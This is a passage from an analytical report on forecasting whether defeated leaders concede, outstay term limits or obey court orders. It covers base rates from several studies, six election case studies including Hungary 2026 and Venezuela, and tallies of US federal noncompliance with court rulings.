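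Little and Meng also found that losing incumbents concede more often than losing challengers. This surprised them, since incumbents have more means to resist, but a selection effect could produce the difference even if both groups had the same attitudes. Suppose 100 incumbents and 100 challengers are about to lose fairly, and 60 in each group would concede.

- Of the 40 incumbents who would refuse to concede, 30 rig the count and officially win. The record then has 70 losing incumbents, of whom 60 concede, a rate of 86%.
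- The rigging also adds 30 cheated challengers to the official losers, and none of them concedes. The record then has 130 losing challengers, of whom 60 concede, a rate of 46%.

Little nevertheless thinks the real effect is "probably causal", meaning that holding office itself makes a loser more likely to concede. That is also plausible because, for example, an incumbent whose own officials ran the election can't easily claim that the other side stole it. Both explanations may be partly right, but they lead to different forecasts for a ruler whom foreign pressure has forced into an election she would otherwise have rigged. If selection explains the gap, her incumbency is no reason to expect her to concede.

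Accounts of the study conflict on whether one concession makes the next more likely. The abstract for Meng's talk, Stanford FSI's *Throwin' in the Towel* (2024), said that it does, but a write-up of the same talk stressed that past concessions do not guarantee future ones. The latest abstract of *Presidential Election Concessions* no longer makes the claim, and Little summarises the result as "weak evidence for conceding being a norm". A previous concession should therefore move a forecast only slightly. In Mexico, Francisco Labastida, the governing party's candidate, accepted defeat in 2000. At the next election Andrés Manuel López Obrador, an opposition candidate, refused to accept his loss and exclaimed "to hell with institutions!", as openDemocracy recounts. His refusal did not prevent him from later becoming president.

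This is consistent with Bas and Stone's finding about earlier voluntary handovers. Their finding is about leaders leaving office, whereas most of the losers in Little and Meng's data were not in office.

### Congressional losers in the United States

Bright Line Watch's *Refusing to admit defeat?* gives more detail on a narrower group, the runners-up in 884 US House and Senate contests in 2020 and 2022. Three research assistants searched separately for each candidate's public statements. They usually counted candidates who first refused but later conceded as having conceded.

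Overall, 65% of losers conceded, 8% explicitly refused and 31% made no statement that the researchers could find. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) If Bright Line Watch had grouped silence with refusal, as Little and Meng do, its headline finding would have been that about a third of losers did not concede. A forecaster who treated every missing concession as a refusal would overestimate the refusal rate by a factor of about four.

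| | Democrats 2020 | Democrats 2022 | Republicans 2020 | Republicans 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceded | 76% | 73% | 45% | 59% |
| Explicitly refused | 2% | 0% | 20% | 8% |

The share of losing Republican candidates who refused to concede fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, although the party, the institutions and the office were the same. In 2020 Trump was on the ballot and was himself refusing to concede, which suggests that candidates follow their party's leader. But 2022 was a midterm rather than a presidential year, and the candidates were different, so these two elections cannot establish how much his example mattered.

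Experience in elected office also predicted whether losing candidates conceded. In races with a margin of ten points or more, 8% of candidates who had never held office refused to concede, compared with none of those who had. Experienced politicians may care more about their reputations, or parties may pick more cautious people for winnable seats.

Most of these candidates had never held elected office, so they had no office to hand over and lost little by refusing to concede. Their statements are much more useful for predicting what losers will say than for predicting whether a president will leave office.

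### Disputes and what losers want from them

A loser who disputes a result may want something other than the office. Hernandez-Huerta (2015), in *Post-Election Disputes in Democracies*, coded what runners-up did in 180 presidential elections in democracies between 1974 and 2012. Disputes followed 21% of them.

Hernández-Huerta explains these disputes as bargaining, which he called "blackmail" in the subtitle of a later article, *Disputed Elections in Presidential Democracies* (2020). The winner of a presidential election takes the whole executive, so the runner-up's party depends on its seats in congress for influence. A party with enough seats to block laws can already extract concessions from the new president, while a party in a weak position can gain some influence by challenging the result and then offering to stop. He found that losing parties in a weak position in congress were more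 likely to dispute the result, even after he controlled for the quality of the election and the margin of victory. He also tested the idea on 74 elections for governor in Mexico and interviewed 21 runners-up about their motives.

That makes the distribution of seats a useful indicator, because polls give some idea of it in advance. However, controlling for measured election quality does not remove undetected fraud, and a party that suffered fraud in the presidential race may have lost seats to it as well. The study also excludes autocracies by design, and it counts a dispute that ends in a deal the same as one that ends in an attempt to seize power.

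International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2024* (2024) covers a shorter period but almost every country, with 221 national elections in 159 countries between May 2020 and April 2024. A losing party or candidate publicly rejected the result in 19.5% of these elections, and someone went to court in 19.5%, though the two groups overlap heavily. Opposition parties boycotted or called for a boycott in 11.3%. International IDEA puts the share of elections with at least one kind of dispute at one in three overall and more than 70% in Africa.

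The 19.5% is close to Hernández-Huerta's 21%, but the two figures measure different things. International IDEA counts an election if any losing party, however minor, rejects the result, and the more parties run, the more likely it is that one will object. The rate for the main loser alone should therefore be lower than 19.5% in the same elections. One case, Sierra Leone's 2023 election, does look like bargaining. The main opposition party rejected the result, some of its members refused to take their seats, and international mediators eventually obtained an agreement to investigate the election.

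Experts rated the disputed elections as worse run than the others on every component of an index of electoral integrity. International IDEA concludes that disputes probably reflect real problems with credibility more than the stakes. Presidents in countries with disputed elections had barely more formal power than presidents elsewhere (4.81 against 4.76 on an index of executive power). This does not refute Przeworski's argument about stakes, because formal powers are only part of what a loser gives up, and the index of executive power does not measure other stakes such as the risk of prison.

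### Close results and landslides

Little and Meng found that losers are most likely to concede when the margin is between 5% and 10%. Bright Line Watch found the same pattern in congressional races. In that range, 85% of runners-up conceded in 2020 and 100% in 2022, compared with 69% and 96% in closer races and 50% and 48% in landslides.

Losers probably have different reasons for not conceding very close races and landslides. A recount might change the winner of a very close race, so the loser has a reason to wait or object. In the closest congressional races of 2020, 38% of losing Republicans refused to concede and 48% conceded. In congressional landslides, the losers who did not concede were mostly candidates who had never had a chance and said nothing about the result. In presidential elections, a landslide can be a sign of fraud. International IDEA found that winners averaged 67.3% of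 the vote in disputed presidential elections and 63.4% in undisputed ones, and losers disputed several results in which the winner had more than 80%.

A forecaster should check whether the count is trustworthy before using the margin. A narrow defeat under a trusted count raises the chance of a challenge, but an 85% victory for a ruler who controls the count is very weak evidence of how she would have treated a defeat.

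### Presidents who reach a term limit

A term limit also requires a leader to give up office, though he may still be popular. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) identified 234 occasions in 106 countries since 2000 when a president's final permitted term was due to expire. They used news reports and scholarly work to establish whether each president tried to stay and how. Rulers can keep out of a record of election losers by cancelling or rigging the vote, but keeping out of this one is harder because the constitution sets the expiry date, and the researchers used the original date even if the president later changed it.

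They found 60 attempts, about a quarter of the 234. They describe this as about a third of incumbents who reached the end of their term, perhaps because some of the 234 left earlier. The share was about half outside the most consolidated democracies. Two thirds of the attempts succeeded.

Not one of the 60 ignored the constitution outright. An earlier study had found nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993, but since 2000 the presidents have all used legal procedures:

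| Main strategy | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

These presidents evaded the term limit rather than openly defying it. A forecasting question about whether a president will "refuse to leave office" could therefore resolve as "no" in all 60 cases, including the 40 or so in which he kept power. The wording has to cover amendments, favourable court rulings and postponed elections, starting years before the term ends.

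Popular resistance was the main reason that attempts to amend term limits failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their legislatures. This resistance fits Fearon's idea that people can coordinate around a visible event, since an amendment is public and has a date. Courts did much less to stop evasion. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court halted an attempt, by Álvaro Uribe in 2010, and courts helped the president in 30% of successful evasions.

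The two-thirds success rate applies to presidents who thought it worth trying. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew it would fail, and Versteeg and colleagues do not count him. They also had to judge which half-formed attempts to count. They included President Chiluba of Zambia, who withdrew his support for an amendment the day before its introduction in parliament, but left out Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina, whose supporters suggested a third term though she took no action herself. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit a past or future president rather than the one in office.

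### Base rates and indicators

The rates below are starting points for different questions, so the one to use is in the row that matches the event in the resolution criteria. The last row, from Bas and Stone's model, is the only direct estimate of whether a defeated leader stays in office, but it is also the least certain.

| Event | Rough rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An election changes the governing party, with no earlier alternation | 11% | Przeworski, 1788–2008 |
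| The same, after two alternations | 43% | Przeworski |
| The main losing presidential candidate makes no strong concession | Just under 40% | Little and Meng, 2020–24 |
| The runner-up disputes the result in a presidential democracy | 21% | Hernández-Huerta, 1974–2012 |
| Any losing party rejects a national result | 19.5% | International IDEA, 2020–24 |
| A losing candidate for the US Congress explicitly refuses to concede | 8% | Bright Line Watch, 2020 and 2022 |
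| A president tries to outstay a term limit | 25–33%, or about 50% outside the strongest democracies | Versteeg and colleagues, since 2000 |
| A typical leader who has lost stays in office | 31% | Bas and Stone, 1945–2008 |

Several indicators can then raise or lower the forecast. Election credibility has the broadest support, since it distinguishes disputed from undisputed results in International IDEA's data, and regime type distinguishes candidates who concede from those who do not in Little and Meng's. Past alternations in power lower the risk of a constitutional breakdown. A previous voluntary handover makes leaving office more likely, but a previous concession speech adds little. A weak position in congress makes a runner-up more likely to dispute the result. In the American data, refusal to concede was more common among Republicans in the year their leader refused, and among candidates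 who had never held office. Little and Meng found no significant effect of the candidate's gender or ideology.

Earlier attempts to get around a term limit probably deserve a lot of weight too, because they show what a ruler does when the rules require her to leave. However, none of these studies tests whether such rulers later refuse to accept an election defeat. Many of the indicators also overlap. Countries with many past alternations tend to have credible elections and trusted counts, so a forecaster who adjusts fully for each will count much of the same evidence several times.

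## Case reports: six elections in which refusal was possible

Base rates give a forecaster a starting point, while these six recent elections help explain how a particular loser comes to leave or stay. The leaders of Botswana (2024) and Hungary (2026) conceded quickly, although their parties had governed for 58 and 16 years. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia conceded in December 2016, changed his mind a week later, and left in January after West African troops crossed the border. Donald Trump in 2020 and Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil in 2022 tried to overturn their defeats and failed. Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela claimed victory in July 2024, and his government never published the polling-station tallies.

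Several of these six elections are famous only because of what the loser did, so the fact that four of the losers resisted is no reason to expect two thirds of losers to resist. The cases are useful for seeing whose cooperation a refusal needed and what those people did when the loser asked for it.

### Scoring the cases before the vote

The grid below scores each case only on what was public before the vote, to keep knowledge of the outcome from influencing the scores. A plus means the indicator favoured compliance, a minus means it favoured resistance, and a zero means it was mixed or weak. The Gambian election commission, for example, gets a minus because Jammeh appointed its members, even though its chairman later announced Jammeh's defeat.

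| | Botswana | Hungary | Gambia | United States | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about accepting defeat | 0 | + | 0 | − | − | − |
| Leader's legal exposure | + | − | − | 0 | − | − |
| Chance of returning to office | + | + | − | + | + | − |
| Control of security forces | + | 0 | − | + | 0 | − |
| Control of election authority | 0 | − | − | + | + | − |
| Outsiders can verify the count | + | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
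| Pressure from abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| **Sum** | **+4** | **+1** | **−4** | **+3** | **+2** | **−5** |
| Margin (known afterwards) | Landslide in seats | Landslide in seats | 4 points | 4.5 points | 1.8 points | Landslide, on the opposition's tallies |
| Loser's response | Conceded | Conceded | Conceded, then refused | Tried to reverse it | Tried to reverse it | Stayed |

The sums are poor at predicting who will resist, since they make Trump and Bolsonaro look likelier to comply than Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister. They are better at predicting who keeps power, because independent election officials and a checkable count mostly affect whether resistance succeeds, which is the fourth link in the chain. Trump and Bolsonaro both resisted and failed to keep power.

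The leaders' earlier statements about losing were more informative about the third link. Asked in September 2020 whether he would commit to a peaceful transfer of power, Trump answered "we're going to have to see what happens". Bolsonaro said in 2021 that his future held prison, death or victory. Maduro warned of a "bloodbath" eleven days before the vote. Orbán told an interviewer in 2025 that he held the record for longest time as opposition leader as well as prime minister, according to Spotmedia's *Hungary braces for a post-election battle*, a republished Politico article of March 2026. This came close to saying he would accept defeat, but he did not promise to. Jammeh was harder to read, because he called the Gambian voting system impossible to rig but had also told the BBC in 2011 that he would rule for a billion years if God willed it.

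This pattern deserves only modest weight. If someone filled in seven rows by tossing coins, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one row perfectly separated the two leaders who complied from the four who resisted. The chance is higher when the person filling in the rows already knows how each election ended.

Trump and Bolsonaro both resisted defeat even though they could run again, in 2024 and 2026 respectively, which is not what Przeworski's account suggests. The chance of returning to office is a reason to comply only if refusing would spoil that chance. Trump refused, ran again and won. Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and the Supreme Court sentenced him in September 2025 to more than 27 years in prison for attempting a coup. Before the vote, a forecaster would have needed to judge how courts and voters would treat a failed refusal, as well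 as whether the leader was eligible to run.

### Botswana

Botswana's governing party won only four of 65 seats in October 2024 (Brown and Treadwell, 2025, *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy*). President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had confirmed the result, saying "We lost this election massively", and formally handed over the presidency within days. Botswana's army stayed out of politics, and Masisi faced no serious prosecution. The grid's main uncertainty was the one Alvarez and colleagues had raised about his party, which had never lost an election before 2024.

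Brown and Treadwell suggest that diplomats ask candidates to promise in advance to concede if they lose. In 2023, most of Liberia's parties signed a declaration committing them to accept the results and take disputes to court, and President George Weah conceded that year. One signatory's compliance is weak evidence that such pledges work, especially since a candidate who already intends to comply gives up nothing by signing. A refusal to sign might be more informative.

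### What observers expected of Orbán

Hungary is the best case for guarding against hindsight bias because several observers published their expectations before the vote of 12 April 2026. Independent polls showed Péter Magyar's opposition party, Tisza, well ahead of Orbán's Fidesz.

The political scientist Gábor Tóka made the most precise prediction, in the article that Spotmedia republished. He did not expect Orbán to concede easily unless the defeat was overwhelming. He thought Orbán would challenge results in individual districts and perhaps encourage street protests, mainly to weaken the new government and improve his chances of returning. But he doubted that Orbán would ignore the result altogether, since that could ruin a comeback. In the same article, Zsuzsanna Szelényi, a former Fidesz member of parliament, feared that Orbán might use a state of emergency to block a government with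 only a simple majority. She called a two-thirds majority for Tisza "the cleanest route to a transfer of power" in *Win or Lose, Orbán Has Broken Hungary's Democracy* (2026).

Three days before the vote, Gizińska (2026), in *3 days to the election*, reached a nearly opposite view of a landslide. With two thirds of the seats, Tisza could dismantle everything that Fidesz had built, so Fidesz would have more reason to obstruct. Her extreme case, a "legal constitutional coup", belonged to this scenario. She also described how a delay could work:

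- Fidesz could appeal against the results through several levels of commissions and courts.
- In the 30 days before the new parliament met, the outgoing two-thirds majority could amend the constitution.
- The government could extend its emergency powers to rule by decree.
- The president could nominate a prime minister who had no majority.

Both views fit the loser's calculation. A landslide lowers the loser's chance of winning a fight over the result, as Szelényi's view implies, but it also makes losing worse, as Gizińska's view implies. The theory does not establish which effect is larger.

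*What Happens After Hungary's Election?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, rated the likelihood of four scenarios in words. It rated a Tisza win followed by Orbán's concession "medium", a count too close to call "medium", a Tisza win after which Orbán declared victory anyway "low to medium", and a Fidesz win "low". These ratings imply that Orbán was more likely to concede a clear defeat than the first "medium" suggests. If they mean 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, the chance that he would concede a clear defeat is 40 / (40 + 15), or 73%. It falls to 55% if half of the close counts would also have ended in a Tisza win that Orbán disputed. CSIS added that a concession would have looked unlikely a month earlier, and attributed the change to Tisza's steady polling and the failure of Orbán's attacks on Magyar. Both are reasons to expect Orbán to lose, but they are little evidence of whether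 he would then concede.

### Why he conceded

Orbán congratulated Magyar less than three hours after the polls closed, which *Hungary's Viktor Orbán concedes defeat, ending 16 years in power* (Michigan Public, 2026) called surprisingly early. In his speech he described the result as "painful and clear" but named neither Magyar nor Tisza (bne IntelliNews, *Viktor Orban concedes loss in Hungary election, congratulates Peter Magyar*, 2026). Within days, Magyar said the president had assured him that parliament would probably meet on 6 or 7 May (Spike, *Hungary's Orbán calls for his party's renewal after stunning election defeat*, 2026). Both dates were inside the 30-day period and left little room for delay.

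The landslide is a good explanation for the speed. Tisza had 138 of 199 seats on election night, five more than it needed to amend the constitution, and 141 after the final count, according to ECPS's *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*. Orbán would have had to overturn 39 of the election-night seats to take away its ordinary majority. Protests and lawsuits would not have weakened the new government much either, so the motive Tóka had described largely disappeared. Orbán's own electoral rules made the defeat bigger. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, explains that they gave extra weight to rural votes and bonus seats to whichever party swept the countryside, which for years had been Fidesz. In 2026 Tisza won 93 of 106 constituencies.

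A landslide can work this way only if people can see it. OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), the international observers' summary, found that voters had a genuine choice and candidates could campaign freely, although the playing field was not level. The election commission favoured Fidesz, but it held its sessions in public and published its decisions promptly, according to ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings* (2026). Falsifying a defeat of this size in front of party workers and foreign observers would have been very difficult.

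In *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State*, Madlovics and Magyar (2026) give a harsher explanation, arguing that Orbán had the legal tools to annul the vote and no moral objection to using them, but could not rely on the security forces to suppress the protests that would follow. (Bálint Magyar is a sociologist and former liberal minister, not the party leader of the same surname.) The police had not enforced a ban on the 2025 Pride march against hundreds of thousands of people. Two captains had publicly broken with the government, and one claimed that 90% of personnel wanted political change. Soldiers and police received a bonus of six months' pay just before the election, but had no lasting share in the regime's wealth.

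They published this after the result, but Kapronczay and Race Maksimovic (2026) had reported before the vote, in *The Day After Hungary's Pivotal Election*, that police officers and soldiers were calling for change and that the police had publicly contradicted a Fidesz politician. So the weak loyalty of the security forces was an indicator available in advance. It is much less clear that Orbán would have used force if he had been able to. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) points out that he left office after losing in 2002 and came back in 2010. He also said after the 2026 defeat, "I too thought that we were going to win", which, if true, suggests that he had no detailed plan for refusing.

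Orbán had less at stake in 2002, when he had governed for only four years and faced no threat comparable to Magyar's promise to prosecute corruption. That threat should have made him more likely to resist in 2026, and CSIS had warned about it. The combination of a huge loss, a visible vote count and security forces of doubtful loyalty most likely outweighed it. Because all three favoured leaving, we cannot separate their effects using one election. A narrow defeat would have been a much better test.

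### Who refused to cooperate

In each of the three failed attempts to stay in office, the loser asked for help and somebody declined to give it, so these cases give more direct evidence about other people's decisions.

| Case | Date | Who refused | What they would not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambia | 2 December 2016 | Alieu Momar Njai, election commission chairman | Withhold the opposition's victory |
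| Gambia | 18 January 2017 | Ousman Badjie, army chief | Fight the West African force |
| United States | 23 November 2020 | Aaron Van Langevelde, Republican on Michigan's canvassing board | Delay certification |
| United States | 1 December 2020 | William Barr, attorney general | Support claims of decisive fraud |
| United States | 2 January 2021 | Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state | "Find" 11,780 votes |
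| United States | 3 January 2021 | Senior Justice Department officials | Serve under a new head who would support Trump's claims |
| United States | 6 January 2021 | Mike Pence, vice president | Reject electoral votes |
| Brazil | 23 November 2022 | Alexandre de Moraes, head of the electoral court | Annul votes from older machines |
| Brazil | December 2022 | Commanders of the army and air force | Support a decree to keep Bolsonaro in power |

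In the Gambia, Jammeh conceded on 2 December and reversed his concession on 9 December. In between, on 5 December, the electoral commission corrected an error in the results, which cut his losing margin from about nine points to four. Two days later, a leader of the winning coalition told the Guardian that the new government would prosecute Jammeh within a year. The threat fits the theory's prediction about unsafe retirement, but the correction gave him an excuse at almost the same time, so nobody can be sure which mattered more.

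He then asked the Supreme Court to annul the election, but his own dismissals had left it without enough judges to sit since 2015. The regional bloc ECOWAS assembled a force led by Senegal. It entered the country on 19 January, the day his opponent Adama Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Dakar. Jammeh flew into exile two days later, under threat from this force and with public assurances from ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations about his safety and property. Foreign pressure scores zero in the grid because few forecasters could have given much weight to an invasion before the vote.

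Trump needed many more people to cooperate. Joe Biden had 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232, and the smallest change that would have denied Biden a majority was to reverse Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, where he led by about 43,000 votes combined. If officials in each state had an independent 30% chance of cooperating, the chance that all three states would do so was 0.3³, or under 3%. Their decisions were not really independent, since an official who saw two other states cooperate might have found it easier to follow. Early refusals, such as Michigan's in November, probably made later ones easier for the same reason.

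Several of those who refused were Republicans, and Trump himself had appointed Barr, so party loyalty was a poor guide to what they would do. Their legal duties were a clearer guide, and the president could not dismiss state officials. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had also given a useful signal about the army when he told members of Congress in August 2020 that the military had no role in settling an election dispute.

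The outcome in Brazil depended more on a few senior officers. Bolsonaro never conceded, though on 1 November he let his chief of staff begin the transition. The commanders of the army and the air force later told the federal police that he had discussed with them a decree to overturn the result, and that they had refused to support it. They said the navy's commander had offered his troops. Bolsonaro admitted discussing constitutional options but denied planning a coup. The two commanders had reason to present themselves as loyal to the constitution, but the Supreme Court accepted the core of their account when it convicted Bolsonaro.

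The people who could have made a coup work had refused to support one weeks before the riot of 8 January 2023, when Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília, but the public learned of this only in 2024. Someone forecasting from television pictures on the day of the riot would have wrongly thought the danger was at its peak.

### Venezuela, where the ruling circle stayed

Maduro had more reason to resist than any of the others. EUAA's *Aftermath of US intervention* notes that American prosecutors charged him with drug trafficking in 2020. His allies ran the electoral council, the Supreme Court and the army. The council declared him the winner of the 28 July 2024 election with about 51% of the vote. But Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet, and party witnesses are entitled to copies. Opposition volunteers collected sheets from more than 80% of the machines and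 put them online. The sheets showed Edmundo González winning by about 67% to 30%.

Maduro's defeat was large and visible, and Venezuelans protested the day after the vote. In Fearon's model, that should have been enough to make him leave. But the security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and no senior commander broke with him. Juan Carlos Delpino, one of the electoral council's five members, publicly objected to the lack of transparency in August, without effect. A visible breach helps people coordinate, but they also need a realistic chance of winning.

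American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York for trial, according to DW's *Venezuela* (2026). This ended his rule, but his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over instead of the election's winner. The constitution requires an election within 30 days if a president becomes permanently unavailable, but the Supreme Court called Maduro's absence "temporary", according to WGBH's *Venezuela swears in interim leader* (2026). The court thus evaded the requirement by reading it narrowly. Its ruling would also make it hard to resolve a forecasting question about whether Maduro was "still president", which is a reason to ask instead whether the winner has taken office.

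Rodríguez's 180-day mandate was due to expire on 3 July with no clear arrangement to follow it (MercoPress, *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake*, 2026). By late October, the United States was backing a plan for her to declare the presidency vacant in 2027 (RTVE, *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027*, 2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado, whom the authorities had barred from running in 2024, has been back in Venezuela since October. She says that González, who has not yet returned, will do so "soon" (Rey Maté, *María Corina Machado celebra un mes en Venezuela*, 2026). The fourth round of talks closed on 23 November with eight points on party and media law but no election date (Silva, *Venezuela Talks Still Lack an Election Date*, 2026). The next round starts on 10 December.

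## Compliance records: governments facing adverse court rulings

A large government can lose in court several times a week, so court rulings give forecasters many more cases to learn from than elections, which a president can lose only once every few years. A judge's order also usually states what the loser has to do. Even so, published figures for noncompliance by the US federal government since January 2025 imply rates from under 2% to about 35%, depending on what people count.

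### Counting violations in the United States

The highest figure comes from The Washington Post, which found in July 2025 that the second Trump administration had been accused of resisting court orders in at least 57 of 165 cases that went against it, as The Independent's *What order?* reports. The complaints were about delays and misleading statements in court filings. A White House spokesman denied that officials were defying the courts.

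*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, Associated Press, 2026) reports that district judges ruled the Trump administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits during its first 15 months. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. The count excludes four more lawsuits in which judges criticised the government's response without clearly finding a violation, and more than 250 lapses in individual immigration cases.

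Most of the growth since then has been in habeas corpus cases, in which a detained person asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. In early April, *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) listed 300 immigration cases in which the government had not complied with an order. By December, *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) had raised the total to 1,444. A separate tracker, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), listed at least 740 such cases by June 2026, plus 34 other cases in which courts had raised concerns about noncompliance.

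Two sources help turn these counts into rates. Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo (2026), in *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants*, found 83,328 habeas cases filed between January 2025 and 29 September 2026. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a senior Justice Department official reported 52 violations across 547 cases in New Jersey after a judge ordered the government to review its own record there.

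| Count | Out of | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 cases with an accusation of resistance | 165 cases the government lost | 35% | The Independent |
| 31 lawsuits with a judge's finding of violation | About 250 in which courts blocked the government | 12% | Thanawala |
| The same 31 lawsuits | More than 700 lawsuits against its policies | 4% | Thanawala |
| 52 violations that the government admitted | 547 New Jersey detention cases | 10% | Immigration Policy Tracking Project |
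| 1,444 detention cases with a violated order | 83,328 detention cases filed | Under 2% | Pompilio; Talbot and colleagues |

Accusations outnumber findings because a finding requires a judge to hear the government's explanation and reject it. Some accusations are wrong, and others never lead to a finding because the government complies, or wins on appeal, before the judge decides. The two newspaper counts cover different periods, so the fall from 35% to 12% does not mean the government's behaviour improved.

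The 4% and the 2% understate how often the government violated court orders, because their denominators include many lawsuits and petitions that never produced an order it could violate. A better denominator for detention is a Reuters count, which Common Dreams reported in early 2026, of at least 4,421 detentions that judges had ruled illegal. Dividing the 300 cases from April by that number gives about 7%. This is a rough estimate because the dates differ and many of the 300 involved procedural orders rather than rulings on the detention itself. The New Jersey figure is probably the most useful because someone had to search a fixed set of cases for violations, although one case could contain several violations and another judge later called the list incomplete.

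Counts of violations can be too high or too low. In January, Patrick Schiltz, then the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the government had violated in 74 cases. He later cut the number of cases to 66 and added 77 new ones, as Reason (2026) reported. Some of the New Jersey violations were not in the case records, and Pompilio and Wittes doubt that the judges would have learned of them if the government had not been made to look. Of Pompilio and Wittes's 300 cases, 256 came from Minnesota and New Jersey, where such lists already existed. The rise from 300 to 1,444 therefore reflects a mixture of new violations and better searching.

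Former judges and legal scholars told Thanawala they could recall at most a few violations in a full term under other recent presidents. Nobody appears to have searched those years as carefully, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A forecaster who used the pre-2025 record as a base rate would have been badly wrong.

### What the government did next

Most of the violations in the detention cases were delays or partial compliance. In the April list, 143 cases involved missed or late filings and 110 involved late releases. Judges found in 50 cases that officials had attached conditions to a release that the order did not allow, and in 49 that they had failed to return property. Officials deported someone despite an order in eight. (A case can appear in more than one category.)

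In a typical case, a Minnesota judge ordered immigration officers on 23 January 2026 to release Alberto Castaneda Mondragon, who was shackled to a hospital bed with severe head injuries. The government missed the deadline to confirm his release. On 28 January the judge gave it one hour to promise to release him or face a contempt hearing, at which a court can punish disobedience. Two letters that day apparently satisfied the judge. Pompilio and Wittes conclude that judges eventually got the government to comply in almost all 300 cases, usually by issuing a second order or threatening contempt or daily fines.

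Threats worked best when they named a specific official. Schiltz ordered the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to appear in person unless the agency released a particular detainee, and it released him. In Colorado, ICE officers evaded release orders by escorting people out of a detention centre and immediately arresting them again. Lawyers documented at least 18 people treated this way. After a judge ordered the head of the Denver office to appear in November, officials told the judge that they had ended the practice. Both results fit the earlier point about managers who might go to prison.

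Officials were less willing to give way in lawsuits over policy, backing down in about a third of the 31 that Thanawala examined. In 15 of them, an appeals court or the Supreme Court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. If officials backed down in none of those 15, they backed down in about ten of the 16 in which no higher court helped them.

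The two sides read the 15 cases very differently. Will Chamberlain of the conservative Article III Project said that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning", and the White House said that higher courts had overturned unlawful rulings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a dissent that the Supreme Court was rewarding noncompliance and so eroding respect for the courts. Chamberlain's argument has some merit, because a government that keeps winning on appeal has good reason to think many of the orders against it were mistaken. But officials must obey an order until a higher court suspends it, so a later victory does not turn earlier disobedience into compliance. If officials think they have a 50% chance of relief from a higher court, delaying also looks much better to them than obeying at once.

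Few of the violations were open refusals. Government lawyers usually argued about the meaning of words or said an action fell outside the order. One judge had barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster grants to states conditional on cooperation over immigration. The department kept the condition on some grants but said the condition would apply only if a higher court overrode the judge, who called this "ham-handed". Just Security lists a case closer to open defiance, in which the government confirmed in court that it did not intend to do anything to cure a violation.

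Judges disagree about how much was deliberate. Schiltz said in September 2026 that "most, if not all, of the noncompliance was due to incompetence", though he still thought it had endangered the rule of law. Pompilio and Wittes accept that the government's lawyers were overwhelmed, but find the many individual excuses hard to believe when read together. The answer affects the forecast because more lawyers and better record-keeping should reduce accidental violations but would do little about intentional ones. A government can also choose how many people to arrest and how many lawyers to employ, so incompetence on this scale partly results from its priorities.

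Courts have been slow to punish noncompliance. On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg barred the Trump administration from sending groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, and it transferred them anyway. Eighteen months later, the courts were still considering whether he could investigate this as contempt. A panel of three appeals judges had told him to stop, and the full court heard the dispute on 29 September 2026 without indicating when it would rule (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*, 2026). Judges have occasionally held the administration in contempt. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026) describes the second such finding by one judge.

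### Domestic courts elsewhere

*Compliance* (Diana Kapiszewski and Matthew Taylor, 2013) defines compliance as fully carrying out the actions a ruling calls for, or fully avoiding those it prohibits. As in the earlier definition, motives do not count, so a ministry that tries hard but runs out of money has not complied. But the definition does not specify a time limit. Some of the 110 late releases in the April list were late by only a few hours, and a researcher who checked a month later would have recorded compliance in nearly all 110 cases.

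Courts seldom check systematically whether anyone has obeyed them, but Costa Rica's constitutional chamber set up a system to follow up its own orders. Varun Gauri, Jeffrey Staton and Jorge Vargas Cullell studied it in *The Costa Rican Supreme Court's Compliance Monitoring System* (2015). They found that agencies carried out orders sooner when the court made information about compliance public, as Vanberg's model would predict. But most of the orders concerned individual services such as medical treatment, and publicity may achieve less when a ruling threatens a policy that the government's voters like.

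*Institutions of Independence?* (Vallbé, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 47 European and neighbouring countries between 1945 and 2025. It examines whether governments obey courts more when a country has a judicial council, a body that manages judges' appointments, promotions and discipline. Reformers often recommend such councils to protect against political interference.

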